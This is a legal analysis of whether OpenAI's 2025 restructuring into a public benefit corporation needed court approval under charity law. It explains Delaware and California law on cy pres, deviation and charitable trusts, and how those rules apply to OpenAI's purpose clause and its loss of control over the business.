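# Did OpenAI's Restructuring Need Court Approval under Charity Law?

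## What did OpenAI change, and what is cy pres?

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was founded in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In October 2025, it turned the business under that nonprofit into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change, and nobody asked a court to approve it. Some scholars of nonprofit law had argued that a court must approve any change in a charity's purpose, while OpenAI maintained that its purpose had not changed.

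### The purpose clause and the 2019 structure

Founders create a Delaware corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation. For a charity, the most important part of the certificate is the clause setting out its charitable purpose, because the charity's assets are tied to that purpose. OpenAI's clause has had two versions. The first, from 8 December 2015, is in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit sent to California's Registry of Charitable Trusts. In this version, the nonprofit's specific purpose was to provide "funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", and it promised to open source that technology (publish it for anyone's use) "when applicable". A separate article "irrevocably dedicated" the nonprofit's property to these purposes and barred any private person from taking a share of it.

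The nonprofit amended the certificate on 23 April 2020, according to an open letter by Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal scholars, former OpenAI employees and civic groups that opposed the first restructuring plan. Since the amendment, the specific purpose has been "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit may also support efforts "to safely develop and distribute such technology". The amendment replaced the undertaking to open source the technology with a looser one, to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and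 foundations complained that this amendment was already an unlawful change of purpose. Most of the later argument, though, takes the 2020 wording as given. Under that wording, the purpose is to achieve a result, research is one way to achieve it, and control of a company is not mentioned.

Other wordings in circulation cause some confusion. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) still quoted the 2015 clause four years after the amendment. The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026) concerns a different text, the mission statement on OpenAI's annual tax forms. OpenAI dropped "safely" from that statement in the form for 2024. A tax form describes a charity to the Internal Revenue Service, and rewording it does not amend the certificate.

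The structure that OpenAI replaced in 2025 dates from 2019. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that donors had given the nonprofit $137 million in cash, while its leaders estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. So they created a for-profit limited partnership, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business and the limited partners put up money. The nonprofit owned the general partner, so its board controlled the whole group, as Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz explain. Investors signed agreements that put the charitable purpose ahead of their returns. Under a rule OpenAI announced in *OpenAI LP* (2019), only a minority of the board's members could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those members could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

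OpenAI also capped investors' profits. First-round investors could take out at most 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million stake could return up to $1 billion. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. According to the company's lawyers in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the nonprofit also received a capped stake of its own, at an independent valuation, in return for assets it moved into the partnership. Press reports in 2023 put the nonprofit's equity at only about 2 percent. Its claim on the profits above the caps could therefore be worth more than its equity, but that claim was speculative. It would be worth little if OpenAI did fairly well, and an enormous sum if AGI produced the kind of wealth OpenAI's founders talked about.

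### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 recapitalization

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted more capital than it had imagined, and it said that investors at that scale expected ordinary shares. On 27 December it published a plan to turn the for-profit into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with conventional stock, which would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares in the PBC, hire a staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said this would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history, but the nonprofit would have had no more say over the development of AGI than any other minority shareholder.

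OpenAI had a financial reason to restructure quickly. In April 2025 it closed a $40 billion funding round on terms that could oblige it to return $20 billion if it had not restructured by the end of the year, according to a ProMarket article by Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathleen Jennings and Rob Bonta, were also examining the restructuring. Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI published its plan.

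On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business after all. It attributed this decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. It also confirmed the end of the profit caps. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told employees that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. He described the move to ordinary stock as a simplification and "not a sale".

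OpenAI completed its recapitalization on October 28, 2025, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation holds 26 percent of the new PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft holds roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The foundation also has a warrant, which is a right to acquire more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to "AI resilience", by which he meant technical work to reduce AI's risks. The AI resilience work is closer to the purpose clause than anything on the December 2024 list.

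| | December 2024 plan | October 2025 recapitalization |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The PBC's own board, with the nonprofit as a minority shareholder | The nonprofit, which appoints all of the PBC's directors and can remove them |
| What the nonprofit receives | Shares at an independent valuation; press reports suggested about $30 billion | 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
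| Profit caps | Not mentioned, though all stock would be ordinary stock | Abolished |
| Purpose clause in the certificate | No amendment announced, but new work in health care, education and science | Unchanged |

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites press reports for the $30 billion figure, which was between 9 and 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation. The nonprofit clearly did better than that in October 2025. It is much harder to judge whether it did better than it would have under the 2019 terms, because it gave up its right to all profits above the caps, and OpenAI hasn't published the details of those caps or how many shares the warrant covers.

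The nonprofit's control is also weaker than it was. From 2019 it managed the business through the general partner. Now it chooses the people who manage the business, who are mostly its own directors serving on a second board. Not For Private Gain also notes that the PBC's certificate lets a two-thirds vote of shareholders remove directors, though shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. However, the attorneys general obtained special powers for the nonprofit over safety decisions, among other conditions.

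Neither plan would have turned the nonprofit itself into a company, although news reports often described the project as a conversion. OpenAI also did not announce a new purpose clause. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the mission in the nonprofit's certificate was to remain its mission as of the recapitalization, and the PBC was to have the same mission. Comparing the clause before and after therefore settles very little, because the disagreement is about whether a charity can abandon its purpose, without changing the wording, by giving away the means of pursuing it.

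### Charitable corporations, charitable trusts and the attorney general

A charitable corporation exists only for charitable purposes. It has directors, as a business does, but no owners. OpenAI, Inc., for example, has no stock, and its income may not go to any private person as profit. A charitable corporation holds property in its own name, and its directors decide how to use that property within the limits of its purpose clause.

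In a charitable trust, a trustee has a legal duty to use property for a stated charitable purpose and has no power to choose a different one. Some courts apply the same idea to the assets of a charitable corporation. Corporations can ordinarily amend their certificates, as OpenAI did in 2020, but if a trust attaches to the assets, an amendment may govern only money the charity receives later, while the money it already holds stays tied to the original purpose. Chan Loui makes this distinction when she writes that a charity cannot freely change its purpose for assets already devoted to that purpose.

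The petitioners to the California attorney general argued that a charitable trust covered everything OpenAI, Inc. owned. OpenAI's lawyers disputed that such a trust existed. They also argued that, even if it did, the nonprofit's main assets were its interests in the for-profit, and that nobody had diverted those to private use. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz were more cautious than the petitioners. They wrote that Delaware case law treats a charity's general assets as devoted to its purposes, but that whether assets must stay with one particular purpose depends on the state and on the restrictions attached to them.

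The named beneficiaries of a private trust can go to court if the trustee misuses the money. A charity benefits the public, or some part of it, and the law generally relies on the state attorney general to enforce these duties on the public's behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the beneficiaries whom Jennings represents in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". The California Attorney General claims primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts in that state, and for protecting the assets of out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold property there.

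Under this scheme, a judge decides whether a charity may change its purpose, and the attorney general acts as an advocate. Chan Loui explains that when a charity asks a court to authorize such a change, the attorney general takes part as a necessary party and gives a view. OpenAI obtained a non-objection from each attorney general's office, which is an undertaking not to oppose the transaction rather than a court order.

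### Cy pres and deviation

A court would apply the doctrine of cy pres, from an old French phrase for "as near as possible", to a change of purpose. Cy pres allows a court to redirect charitable assets when their original purpose has failed. The court first establishes what that purpose was and which assets are tied to it. It then asks whether the purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, which are the four types of failure in Chan Loui's summary. If none applies, the assets remain tied to the original purpose. If one does, the court looks for a new purpose as near to the old one as possible, or, as Chan Loui puts it, one that reasonably approximates it.

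Suppose a charity holds $5 million to treat miners with tuberculosis in one valley. The purpose becomes unlawful if the state bans private clinics of this kind, and impossible if the mines close and the miners leave. It becomes impracticable if the cost or difficulty of continuing is out of all proportion to the result, and wasteful if there are three patients left and enough money for three hundred. In any of these cases, a court might let the charity treat other lung diseases in the valley. It should not let the charity build an opera house in the capital, even if many people would enjoy it. Now suppose the clinic is busy, but the directors have found a use for the money that they think would do more good. They would not qualify for cy pres, because having a better use for the money is not one of the four grounds.

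Deviation is a separate and usually easier route, in which a court changes a term about how the charity carries out its purpose without changing the purpose itself. Courts generally allow this when circumstances that the donor did not foresee would make the term defeat or seriously hamper the purpose. For example, if the donor required the clinic to stand on a particular hillside and a landslide destroyed the road, a court could let the charity move the clinic into town, where the miners would get the same treatment as before. The charity does not have to show that the purpose has failed, and the court does not look for the nearest substitute. Where no binding term prevents it, the directors of a charitable corporation can normally make changes without going to court, such as buying a new X-ray machine or opening a second clinic.

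The line between purpose and method is less clear than it looks in the landslide example. Suppose the directors sell the clinic to a commercial hospital chain and spend the proceeds on tuberculosis research. They have abandoned the charity's purpose if it was to run a clinic, but only changed their method if it was to fight tuberculosis. It is even harder to say which they have done if they sell most of the clinic and keep the right to choose its managers. OpenAI's two plans raise the same difficulty. The purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity may be broad enough to cover grants to hospitals and schools, or it may require the charity to keep some control over the technology.

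## When do Delaware and California law send a charity to court?

Delaware and California both forbid a charitable corporation from spending its assets outside its charitable purpose. They differ on how far its directors can change that purpose, and on what happens to the assets it already holds when they do. Neither state requires court approval for every large transaction. Some transactions need only a vote of the directors, while others require the charity to notify the attorney general or get the attorney general's consent. Court approval matters most when a charity wants to use existing assets for a new purpose.

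| What the charity does | Delaware | California |
|---|---|---|
| Amends its purpose clause | Vote of the governing body; no court or attorney general | Vote of the directors, but existing assets probably stay with the old purpose |
| Uses its general assets for a new purpose | Unsettled | Court |
| Uses a gift held in trust for a new purpose | Court | Court |
| Sells substantially all its assets | A vote; no court or attorney general, unless someone sues | 20 days' notice to the attorney general; consent for health facilities |
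| Turns itself into a business | No merger that costs it its charitable status, and no merger at all with a PBC | Attorney general's written approval |
| Reorganises a for-profit subsidiary | Nothing for the reorganisation itself; the charity's directors answer for what it gives up | The same, plus notice if the charity is in effect disposing of substantially all its assets |

### Delaware: the certificate sets the limits

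The two leading Delaware cases grew out of family quarrels. William Donner, who died in 1953, left a foundation whose members split into factions over its grants. By 1960 they had agreed in principle to divide it. The directors gave about 55 percent of its assets, some $25 million, to a new foundation with the same purposes, which Donner's descendants would control. Two of his adoptive daughters sued and lost at trial, and one of them appealed. She argued that the directors of a charity are in the position of trustees, and that trustees may not hand the trust's money to someone else to manage.

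The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against her in *Denckla v. Independence Foundation* (1963). The court assumed that she had described trust law correctly but held that it did not apply, because Donner had given his money outright, and an outright gift to a charitable corporation creates no trust "in a technical sense". The corporation must use the money solely for its corporate purposes and must not act ultra vires (beyond the powers in its certificate). Its assets are trust funds only in a loose sense, and its certificate and bylaws determine how far that trust extends. A donor who wants a real trust has to attach express limits or conditions to the gift.

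The remaining questions were easy because the foundation's purpose was to promote "the well-being of mankind and the alleviation of human suffering", and its certificate let it spend its capital and set up charitable institutions. The judges treated the size of the grant as a matter for the board. In 1945 the foundation had taken over the assets of an earlier Donner charity devoted to cancer research, and the court did not discuss the harder question of whether that money was still restricted to cancer research.

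The second dispute concerned the F.M. Kirby Foundation, which a five-and-dime store magnate created in 1931. By 1985 about 80 percent of its assets were shares in one company, Alleghany, and federal tax law required it to sell nearly all of them by the following year. The foundation swapped 1,118,826 Alleghany shares for 2,062,940 American Express shares that Alleghany owned, at market prices. Fred Kirby was both the foundation's president and Alleghany's chairman, and all four of the foundation's directors owned large blocks of Alleghany stock. Delaware's attorney general, Charles Oberly, challenged the swap and asked the courts to apply the strict rules of trust law, which almost prohibit a trustee from dealing with himself.

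In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply trust law to the Kirby foundation, a charitable corporation. It reasoned that a founder who chooses a corporation over a trust chooses "the far more flexible and adaptable principles of corporate law", and that courts should respect that choice. Corporate law allows a transaction in which directors have a personal interest if independent directors approve it or a court finds it fair. The foundation had no independent directors, so the four directors had to prove that the swap was entirely fair, both in its price and in how they had handled it. The court concluded that it was. The trial judge had found that the foundation got more than it would have from the available alternatives.

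The flexibility has a limit, because the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable corporation owe it "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". They breach the certificate and act ultra vires if their actions pose a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals or put the assets at risk. This is stricter than the rule for an ordinary company, whose directors can take the business in almost any direction. But a court applies the test after somebody complains, so directors do not have to satisfy a judge before they act.

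*Oberly* also offers some support for a deal that an attorney general did not challenge. The court wrote that by failing to challenge a transaction, the attorney general "would effectively ratify it on behalf of the beneficiaries". But the court was discussing conflicts of interest, the attorney general in that case had sued, and nobody proposed to change the foundation's purpose. Applying the sentence to a change of purpose would require further argument.

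Section 242 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a corporation amend its certificate to "change, substitute, enlarge or diminish" its purposes. In a nonstock corporation, which has no shareholders, the governing body adopts a resolution, a majority of all the governing body's members votes for the amendment, and the corporation files it with the state. The certificate can also require a vote of the corporation's members. Section 242 gives no role to a court or the attorney general. The legislature did include the attorney general elsewhere in the corporation law. In one procedure for dissolving a charitable nonstock corporation through the Court of Chancery, the state's court for corporate and trust disputes, the petitioner must give the attorney general a copy of the petition. But section 242 was written for both businesses and charities, so the omission is weak evidence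 about what happens to assets that a charity received under its old purpose.

Section 271 requires a vote when a corporation sells substantially all of its assets. The Kirby plaintiffs argued that the Alleghany swap needed the approval of the foundation's full membership. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, even though the shares made up four-fifths of the foundation's wealth. It asked whether the transaction was out of the ordinary and substantially affected the corporation's "existence and purpose". The foundation's business was holding securities and giving away the profits, both before and after the swap. A charity that exchanged a working hospital for the same shares could hardly claim that its business was unchanged.

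Delaware is much stricter about turning the charity itself into a business. Sections 255 to 258 of the Delaware Code do not authorize a charitable nonstock corporation to merge into another corporation if the merger would cause it to lose or impair its charitable status, and they make no exception for mergers approved by a court or attorney general. Section 253 limits parent-subsidiary mergers in the same way. Section 363, in the Code's *Nonprofit nonstock corporations*, goes further and bars a nonprofit nonstock corporation from any merger with a public benefit corporation.

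Conversion differs from merger because the corporation continues in a new legal form. The Delaware Code's *Conversion of a domestic corporation to other entities* (2012), section 266, gives corporations a general power to convert to other forms, such as limited liability companies, partnerships or out-of-state corporations. A charity that tried to use this power to free its assets for private benefit would at least fall under *Oberly*, because the conversion would be a palpable threat to charitable goals.

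These limits protect only the charity itself. A for-profit subsidiary can reorganise under ordinary business law with its owners' consent, without approval from a court or attorney general. If the charity is one of those owners, though, its directors have to decide what to accept in exchange for its interest and which rights to give up. The special duty applies to that decision, and so does the fairness test if the directors have a personal stake in it.

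### Does cy pres reach a Delaware charity's general assets?

Delaware has codified cy pres, the doctrine that lets a court redirect charitable assets whose purpose has failed. Under section 3541, in the Delaware Code's *Trusts* chapter, nobody may change the charitable purpose of "a trust" except through that section or section 3342. The Court of Chancery must modify or end the trust if its purpose becomes unconstitutional, or if the trust would otherwise no longer serve any purpose of the kinds the section covers. The court then applies the property in a way consistent with the founder's purposes, unless the trust document provides otherwise.

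These grounds are narrower than the usual list, which includes purposes that have become impracticable or wasteful, and narrower than Delaware's own earlier version. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 248*, which created section 3541 in 1979, covered a purpose that had become "indefinite or impossible or impractical of fulfillment". The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Latimer Trust* treated common-law cy pres, which Delaware judges first applied in 1948, as a separate ground from the statute. The court refused, on both grounds and under deviation, to let money left for the upkeep of two burial lots be spent on a cemetery with 22,000 interments. It is doubtful how much of the common-law doctrine remains, because section 3541 now applies "notwithstanding" other law.

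Section 3541 does not mention charitable corporations. A corporation can come under it by acting as the trustee of a particular gift, as the Medical Center of Delaware did in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Estate of du Pont*. The center held funds under the will of Eugene du Pont and asked the court to approve spending that the will did not provide for, arguing that the original uses were no longer practicable. The state's attorney general opposed the request. But the case concerned money that a donor had put in trust, not the center's general assets.

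*Denckla* seems to give the directors a simple way around cy pres for general assets. If an outright gift creates no trust, section 3541 does not apply to it. The directors can then amend the purpose clause under section 242 and spend all the general assets on the new purpose, because it is now the only purpose in the certificate.

Under this argument, the ultra vires rule would restrain only directors who fail to amend the certificate first. A cancer charity could become an opera company by majority vote, which is hard to reconcile with a special duty to advance the charity's goals and protect its assets. A court could also read *Denckla* the opposite way, so that the certificate in force when a donor gave money defines the trust for that money. Neither *Denckla* nor *Oberly* settles the question, because in neither case had the directors amended the charity's purpose and then spent money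 the charity already held on the new purpose.

Section 3541 therefore probably does not reach a charitable corporation's general assets. Delaware law has not settled whether judges would instead use the directors' duties or the ultra vires rule to hold those assets to their original purpose. A careful board would ask the Court of Chancery before relying on an amendment to redirect a large endowment, but a board that did not ask could make a respectable case for its decision.

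### California: a trust over everything the charity owns

California courts start from the opposite presumption. The College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons had trained osteopaths since 1914. Osteopaths held the same medical licenses as other physicians but emphasized the musculoskeletal system and manipulative therapy. In 1961 most of the college's trustees decided to turn it into a conventional medical school and drop "osteopathic" from its name. Three of the 26 trustees sued to stop them. The attorney general had reviewed the plan and decided not to act, because the changes "would not be detrimental to the public interest".

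In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court called that test "clearly incorrect". A charity can use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them in trust, even if another use would also do good. He wrote that the rules for charitable trusts ordinarily apply to charitable corporations too. The college pointed out that its articles of incorporation (California's term for a certificate of incorporation) let it teach every branch of learning related to health. Traynor answered that, if the plaintiffs' allegations were true, the college could teach conventional medicine only as far as that helped train osteopaths.

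In *Holt*, the California Supreme Court held only that the complaint described a breach of trust that a court could stop, though the case is sometimes cited for more. The trial judge had dismissed the case before hearing evidence, so nobody had yet proved that the two kinds of medical education differed enough to matter. Traynor noted in a footnote that the case did not raise cy pres, so *Holt* does not show how the college might have obtained permission to change.

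Thirteen years later, a California appeals court applied the principle to a full set of facts. Queen of Angels Hospital, a nonprofit corporation founded in 1927, ran a hospital in Los Angeles with the help of an order of Franciscan sisters, and had an outpatient clinic in the same building. By the start of the 1970s it was in financial difficulty. In 1971 it leased the hospital to a company, W.D.C. Services, for 25 years, with two ten-year renewal options. The minimum rent was $800,000 a year for the first two years and $1 million a year after that. Queen of Angels kept its clinic and planned to spend much of the rent on new clinics for poor people in east and south central Los Angeles.

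Queen then asked a court to declare the arrangement valid, as a cautious charity might, and named the attorney general, Evelle Younger, as the defendant. It won on the lease at trial but lost on appeal. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, the California Court of Appeal began from the rule that a charitable trust attaches to all the assets of a corporation organized solely for charitable purposes. The corporation creates the trust by declaring its purposes, whether or not donors put conditions on their gifts. Delaware had rejected this step in *Denckla*.

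They then had to decide what Queen's purpose was. The articles listed several purposes, including "acts of Christian charity" and medical treatment "of every kind and character". The judges accepted that these words were broad enough to cover clinics, but the articles did not mention clinics. The corporation's name described a hospital, the first purpose was to operate one, and the others seemed to be written on the assumption that there would be one. The clause on revenue allowed Queen to spend the hospital's income on improving the hospital or on widening its charitable work, which implied that the hospital would keep running.

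Evidence outside the articles supported the same conclusion. Queen had operated a hospital continuously for over forty years, had told state and federal tax authorities that it did so, and had raised money from the public for it. The California Court of Appeal concluded that running a hospital was Queen's "primary purpose". Queen could also run clinics and use some of the hospital's income to pay for them, but it could not give up the hospital to run clinics instead. If it did, its assets would pass to the successors named in its articles, the first of which was a hospital in Santa Barbara.

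The decision is hard on charities. The court assumed that clinics for the poor were a desirable use of the money, but held that this did not matter. It also didn't help Queen that W.D.C. would still run the building as a hospital and pay rent, because Queen itself had stopped doing what it existed to do. However, Queen argued only that its existing articles permitted the plan. It did not argue that running a hospital had become impracticable, though its financial trouble might have given it the beginnings of a cy pres case.

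The appeals court also struck down an agreement to pay $200 a month to every sister in the order over 70, including those who had never worked at the hospital. The order had claimed $16 million for its members' past services, and the trial judge found no basis for the claim. Paying money to people with no right to it is a more familiar kind of breach than the lease.

In California, then, directors can amend the purpose clause for the future, but they would take a large risk if they used existing assets for the new purpose without a judge's permission. The charity could lose those assets. In a 1953 case involving the Los Angeles County Pioneer Society, the California Supreme Court reviewed an order that put a historical society in charge of Pioneer's property after the trial judge found that Pioneer had repudiated its charitable trust.

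Most of California's statutes operate through the attorney general. In *Hardman v. Feinstein* (1987), the California Court of Appeal cited section 5142 of the Corporations Code and the state's charity supervision law as sources of the attorney general's primary responsibility over charitable trusts. Section 5142 allows the attorney general and a short list of people connected with the charity to sue over a breach of charitable trust. A judge can then stop or repair the breach, but the section does not require the charity to ask the court's permission before acting.

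Under Section 5913, a nonprofit public benefit corporation must give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it sells, leases or otherwise disposes of substantially all its assets outside the usual course of its activities. Most California charities take this form, which is different from Delaware's for-profit PBC. The attorney general can waive the notice. The section does not require consent, so an attorney general who objects has 20 days to negotiate or go to court.

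In California, a nonprofit that operates or controls a health facility must get the attorney general's written consent under section 5914 before it transfers a material amount of its assets, or control of them, to a for-profit company. The attorney general can refuse or impose conditions, and must hold a public meeting before deciding. Queen of Angels would need this consent for its lease today. Section 5813.5 also requires the attorney general's written approval before a public benefit corporation with assets can become a business corporation. The legislature has required consent for specific transactions that worried it, but has not enacted such a rule specifically for charities that own technology companies.

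### Which state's law governs a Delaware charity in California?

A charity like OpenAI, incorporated in Delaware but based in San Francisco, can plausibly argue that it is governed by Delaware law, the more relaxed of the two systems. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to relations between a corporation and its directors and members. Delaware law therefore governs how the directors amend the certificate, who has to vote, and how a court reviews a conflict of interest. Sections 5913 and 5813.5 are also part of a law written for nonprofits incorporated in California, so it is far from clear that they bind a Delaware corporation.

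However, California's Supervision Act, which begins at section 12580 of the Government Code, extends to out-of-state charities. The attorney general can require them to register, investigate them and take them to court. These powers are consistent with the internal affairs doctrine, because one state can enforce duties that another state's law defines.

Delaware and California law conflict over whether a trust attaches to a charity's general assets. A court could reasonably treat this as a question about a corporation's powers and its directors' duties, which would make it an internal affair governed by *Denckla*. It could also reasonably treat it as a question about property in California that the charity has promised to the public, which would give a California judge good reason to apply *Queen of Angels*. Delaware has the better claim to decide whether an amendment is valid, since a corporation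 can't sensibly have one purpose clause in Delaware and another in California. California's claim is stronger for assets that a charity built up there, particularly if it raised money from Californians by telling them what the money was for.

The choice of law matters most when directors have amended the charity's purpose and want to apply the new version to assets the charity already held. Without an amendment, judges in both states would ask whether the charity was acting within its written purpose, though their methods might differ. A Delaware judge following *Denckla* would read the certificate and leave much to the board. A California judge following *Queen of Angels* would also consider what the charity had done over the years and what it had told donors and tax officials, and could find a primary purpose narrower than the written one.

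## Did OpenAI's plans change its charitable purpose?

OpenAI never proposed to amend its purpose clause. The case for court approval therefore depended on showing that the December 2024 plan would change the nonprofit's purpose in practice. Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, made that case in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), and Chan Loui took it further in her ProMarket article. Their argument runs as follows:

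1. Control over how OpenAI develops AI was central to the nonprofit's purpose.
2. Giving up that control, and making grants for health care, education and science instead, would change the purpose.
3. A charity needs a court's approval for such a change.
4. The plan would fail the cy pres test, because the old purpose had not failed and the new one was not close to it.

### Was control part of the purpose?

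Chan Loui wrote that the nonprofit's "primary purpose" was to control how OpenAI developed AI. That purpose is hard to find in the certificate. The directors rewrote the purpose clause a year after putting the business into a partnership, and still didn't mention control.

Better evidence exists outside the certificate. Sam Altman told Congress in May 2023 that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its long-term mission, and the first safeguard he listed was the nonprofit's full control of the for-profit. The investor agreements advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Not For Private Gain's April 2025 letter explained when a court could consider such evidence. Delaware and California both read a certificate much as they read a contract. A Delaware judge considers outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous, while a California judge also considers it if the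 words could reasonably have the meaning a party proposes. A promise "to ensure" a good outcome for all of humanity is vague enough that the evidence might well be admitted under either rule.

Some of it helps OpenAI, though. In its Charter, a published statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It also counts its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others to build safe AGI. Chan Loui treats this as proof that the purpose was never to win a race. But if the nonprofit can fulfil its purpose by helping another developer, it can do so without controlling OpenAI. She came close to accepting this in an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose* (2025). She suggested that a truly independent nonprofit might decide that Anthropic, a competitor, was doing a better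 job and give it the money. She and Horwitz also accepted in Bloomberg Law that, under the right conditions, the nonprofit could stop being the parent company.

So control looks more like the nonprofit's main means of pursuing its purpose than the purpose itself. This claim is weaker than the one in ProMarket, but it still counts against the December 2024 plan, because OpenAI did not offer the nonprofit comparable influence over AGI in return for giving up control.

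### Would the grants have served the same purpose?

As Chan Loui understood OpenAI's position, the plan would change only the nonprofit's activities. The nonprofit would still benefit humanity, but would now do so by spending its share of the profits. She thought this argument plausible for a charity with a general purpose. It would have worked for the Donner foundation, whose purpose covered almost any good cause, but OpenAI's purpose clause is about AGI in particular.

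The clause leaves room for some grants, because the nonprofit may support efforts to distribute the technology's "associated benefits" and fund "related educational, economic, and safety policy research and initiatives". A grant to put AI tutors in poor schools would fit, but a grant for a new hospital wing would fit only if it had something to do with AI. OpenAI's announcement named health care, education and science without tying them to AI. Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, complained that "much less ambitious charitable initiatives" were replacing the original mission, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to public benefit model draws criticism from former executives*.

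Even well-chosen grants would have left a problem, because the sentence that permits them begins with "may also", which suggests that they are additions to the main work. In *Queen of Angels*, the hospital corporation could run clinics alongside its hospital but could not give up the hospital to run them. A California judge could easily treat OpenAI's grants the same way. A Delaware judge would probably give the directors more freedom to choose among the activities in the clause, but would still have to ask whether the nonprofit was ensuring anything about AGI once it held only a minority stake and made grants.

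### Would a court have allowed the change?

Chan Loui and Horwitz wrote in Bloomberg Law that a state court "typically must bless" a change of purpose. This fairly describes California law on assets a charity already holds, but Delaware law on a charity's general assets is unsettled. Without an amendment, though, OpenAI would have had to defend the December 2024 plan under the existing clause or ask for permission to depart from it.

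If OpenAI had asked a court to change its purpose, three of the four cy pres grounds would have been hopeless. No law forbids a charity from trying to make AGI benefit humanity, and nothing had made that impossible. Chan Loui argued that the purpose had become more urgent as AGI approached. OpenAI also could not have called the purpose wasteful while complaining that it had too little money.

That leaves impracticability, which Chan Loui and Horwitz called "ill-defined and rarely applied". OpenAI's best evidence for it was financial. In its May 2025 reply to the San Francisco Foundation's petition, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, released in 2020, had needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released in 2018. Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. Many potential investors had declined to join OpenAI's recent funding rounds because of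 its structure, and those who did invest had made near-term changes a condition. OpenAI's lawyers argued that if it could not keep up, companies with no charitable mission would control AGI.

Bethany McLean, a host of the Chicago Booth Review interview, made a similar case. She pointed out that OpenAI's $300 billion valuation could vanish if it lost its technical lead, and that closing OpenAI would not stop others from building AGI. If OpenAI became irrelevant, full control of it would do little to help the nonprofit ensure that AGI benefits humanity.

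Chan Loui and Horwitz answered that the nonprofit exists to protect humanity, so investors' dislike of its constraints would not make its purpose impracticable. In ProMarket, Chan Loui added that AI experts worried about existential risk think OpenAI could pursue AGI more slowly and thoughtfully, and that its nonprofit structure existed for exactly this. Luigi Zingales, McLean's co-host and a signer of the April letter, argued that nonprofit control costs investors money only when the profitable decision is bad for humanity, which is when the public most needs that control. His argument goes too far, since investors might also dislike profit caps or an unfamiliar structure, but it explains why their reluctance is poor evidence that the purpose had failed.

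The disagreement is about whether the nonprofit can fulfil its purpose without a leading AI company. OpenAI's Charter suggests it can't, since it states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" and that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. If a judge accepted this, and also accepted that nobody would fund a leading company under nonprofit control, OpenAI would have shown impracticability. It would then have to offer the nearest available substitute. But if safety advocacy is insufficient, grants to hospitals would serve the purpose even less. The December 2024 plan would have kept the company among the leaders in AI but ended the nonprofit's control of it.

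OpenAI could have replied that the PBC would carry on the mission, because the mission was to be the PBC's stated public benefit. But the charity would no longer have chosen the directors who weighed that benefit against profit.

Chan Loui and Horwitz described a possible closer substitute. The nonprofit would receive fair market value, including compensation for losing control and a share of the value OpenAI expected to create, with enough in liquid assets to fund its operations. More than half of its board would have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. It would monitor AI companies, including OpenAI, and report on what they did. An independent watchdog with tens of billions of dollars is a more convincing successor to OpenAI's nonprofit than a general grantmaker.

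Later events weakened the case for impracticability. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and before completing the recapitalization, it said the new structure would let it raise the capital its mission required. So it had not needed to remove nonprofit control to raise that money. The profit caps may have been a real obstacle, since OpenAI abolished them. But the caps were terms of the investment in the for-profit and were not in the purpose clause, so the directors could probably remove them without cy pres, provided they met their duty to protect the charity's assets.

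### The ultra vires letter and the charitable trust petition

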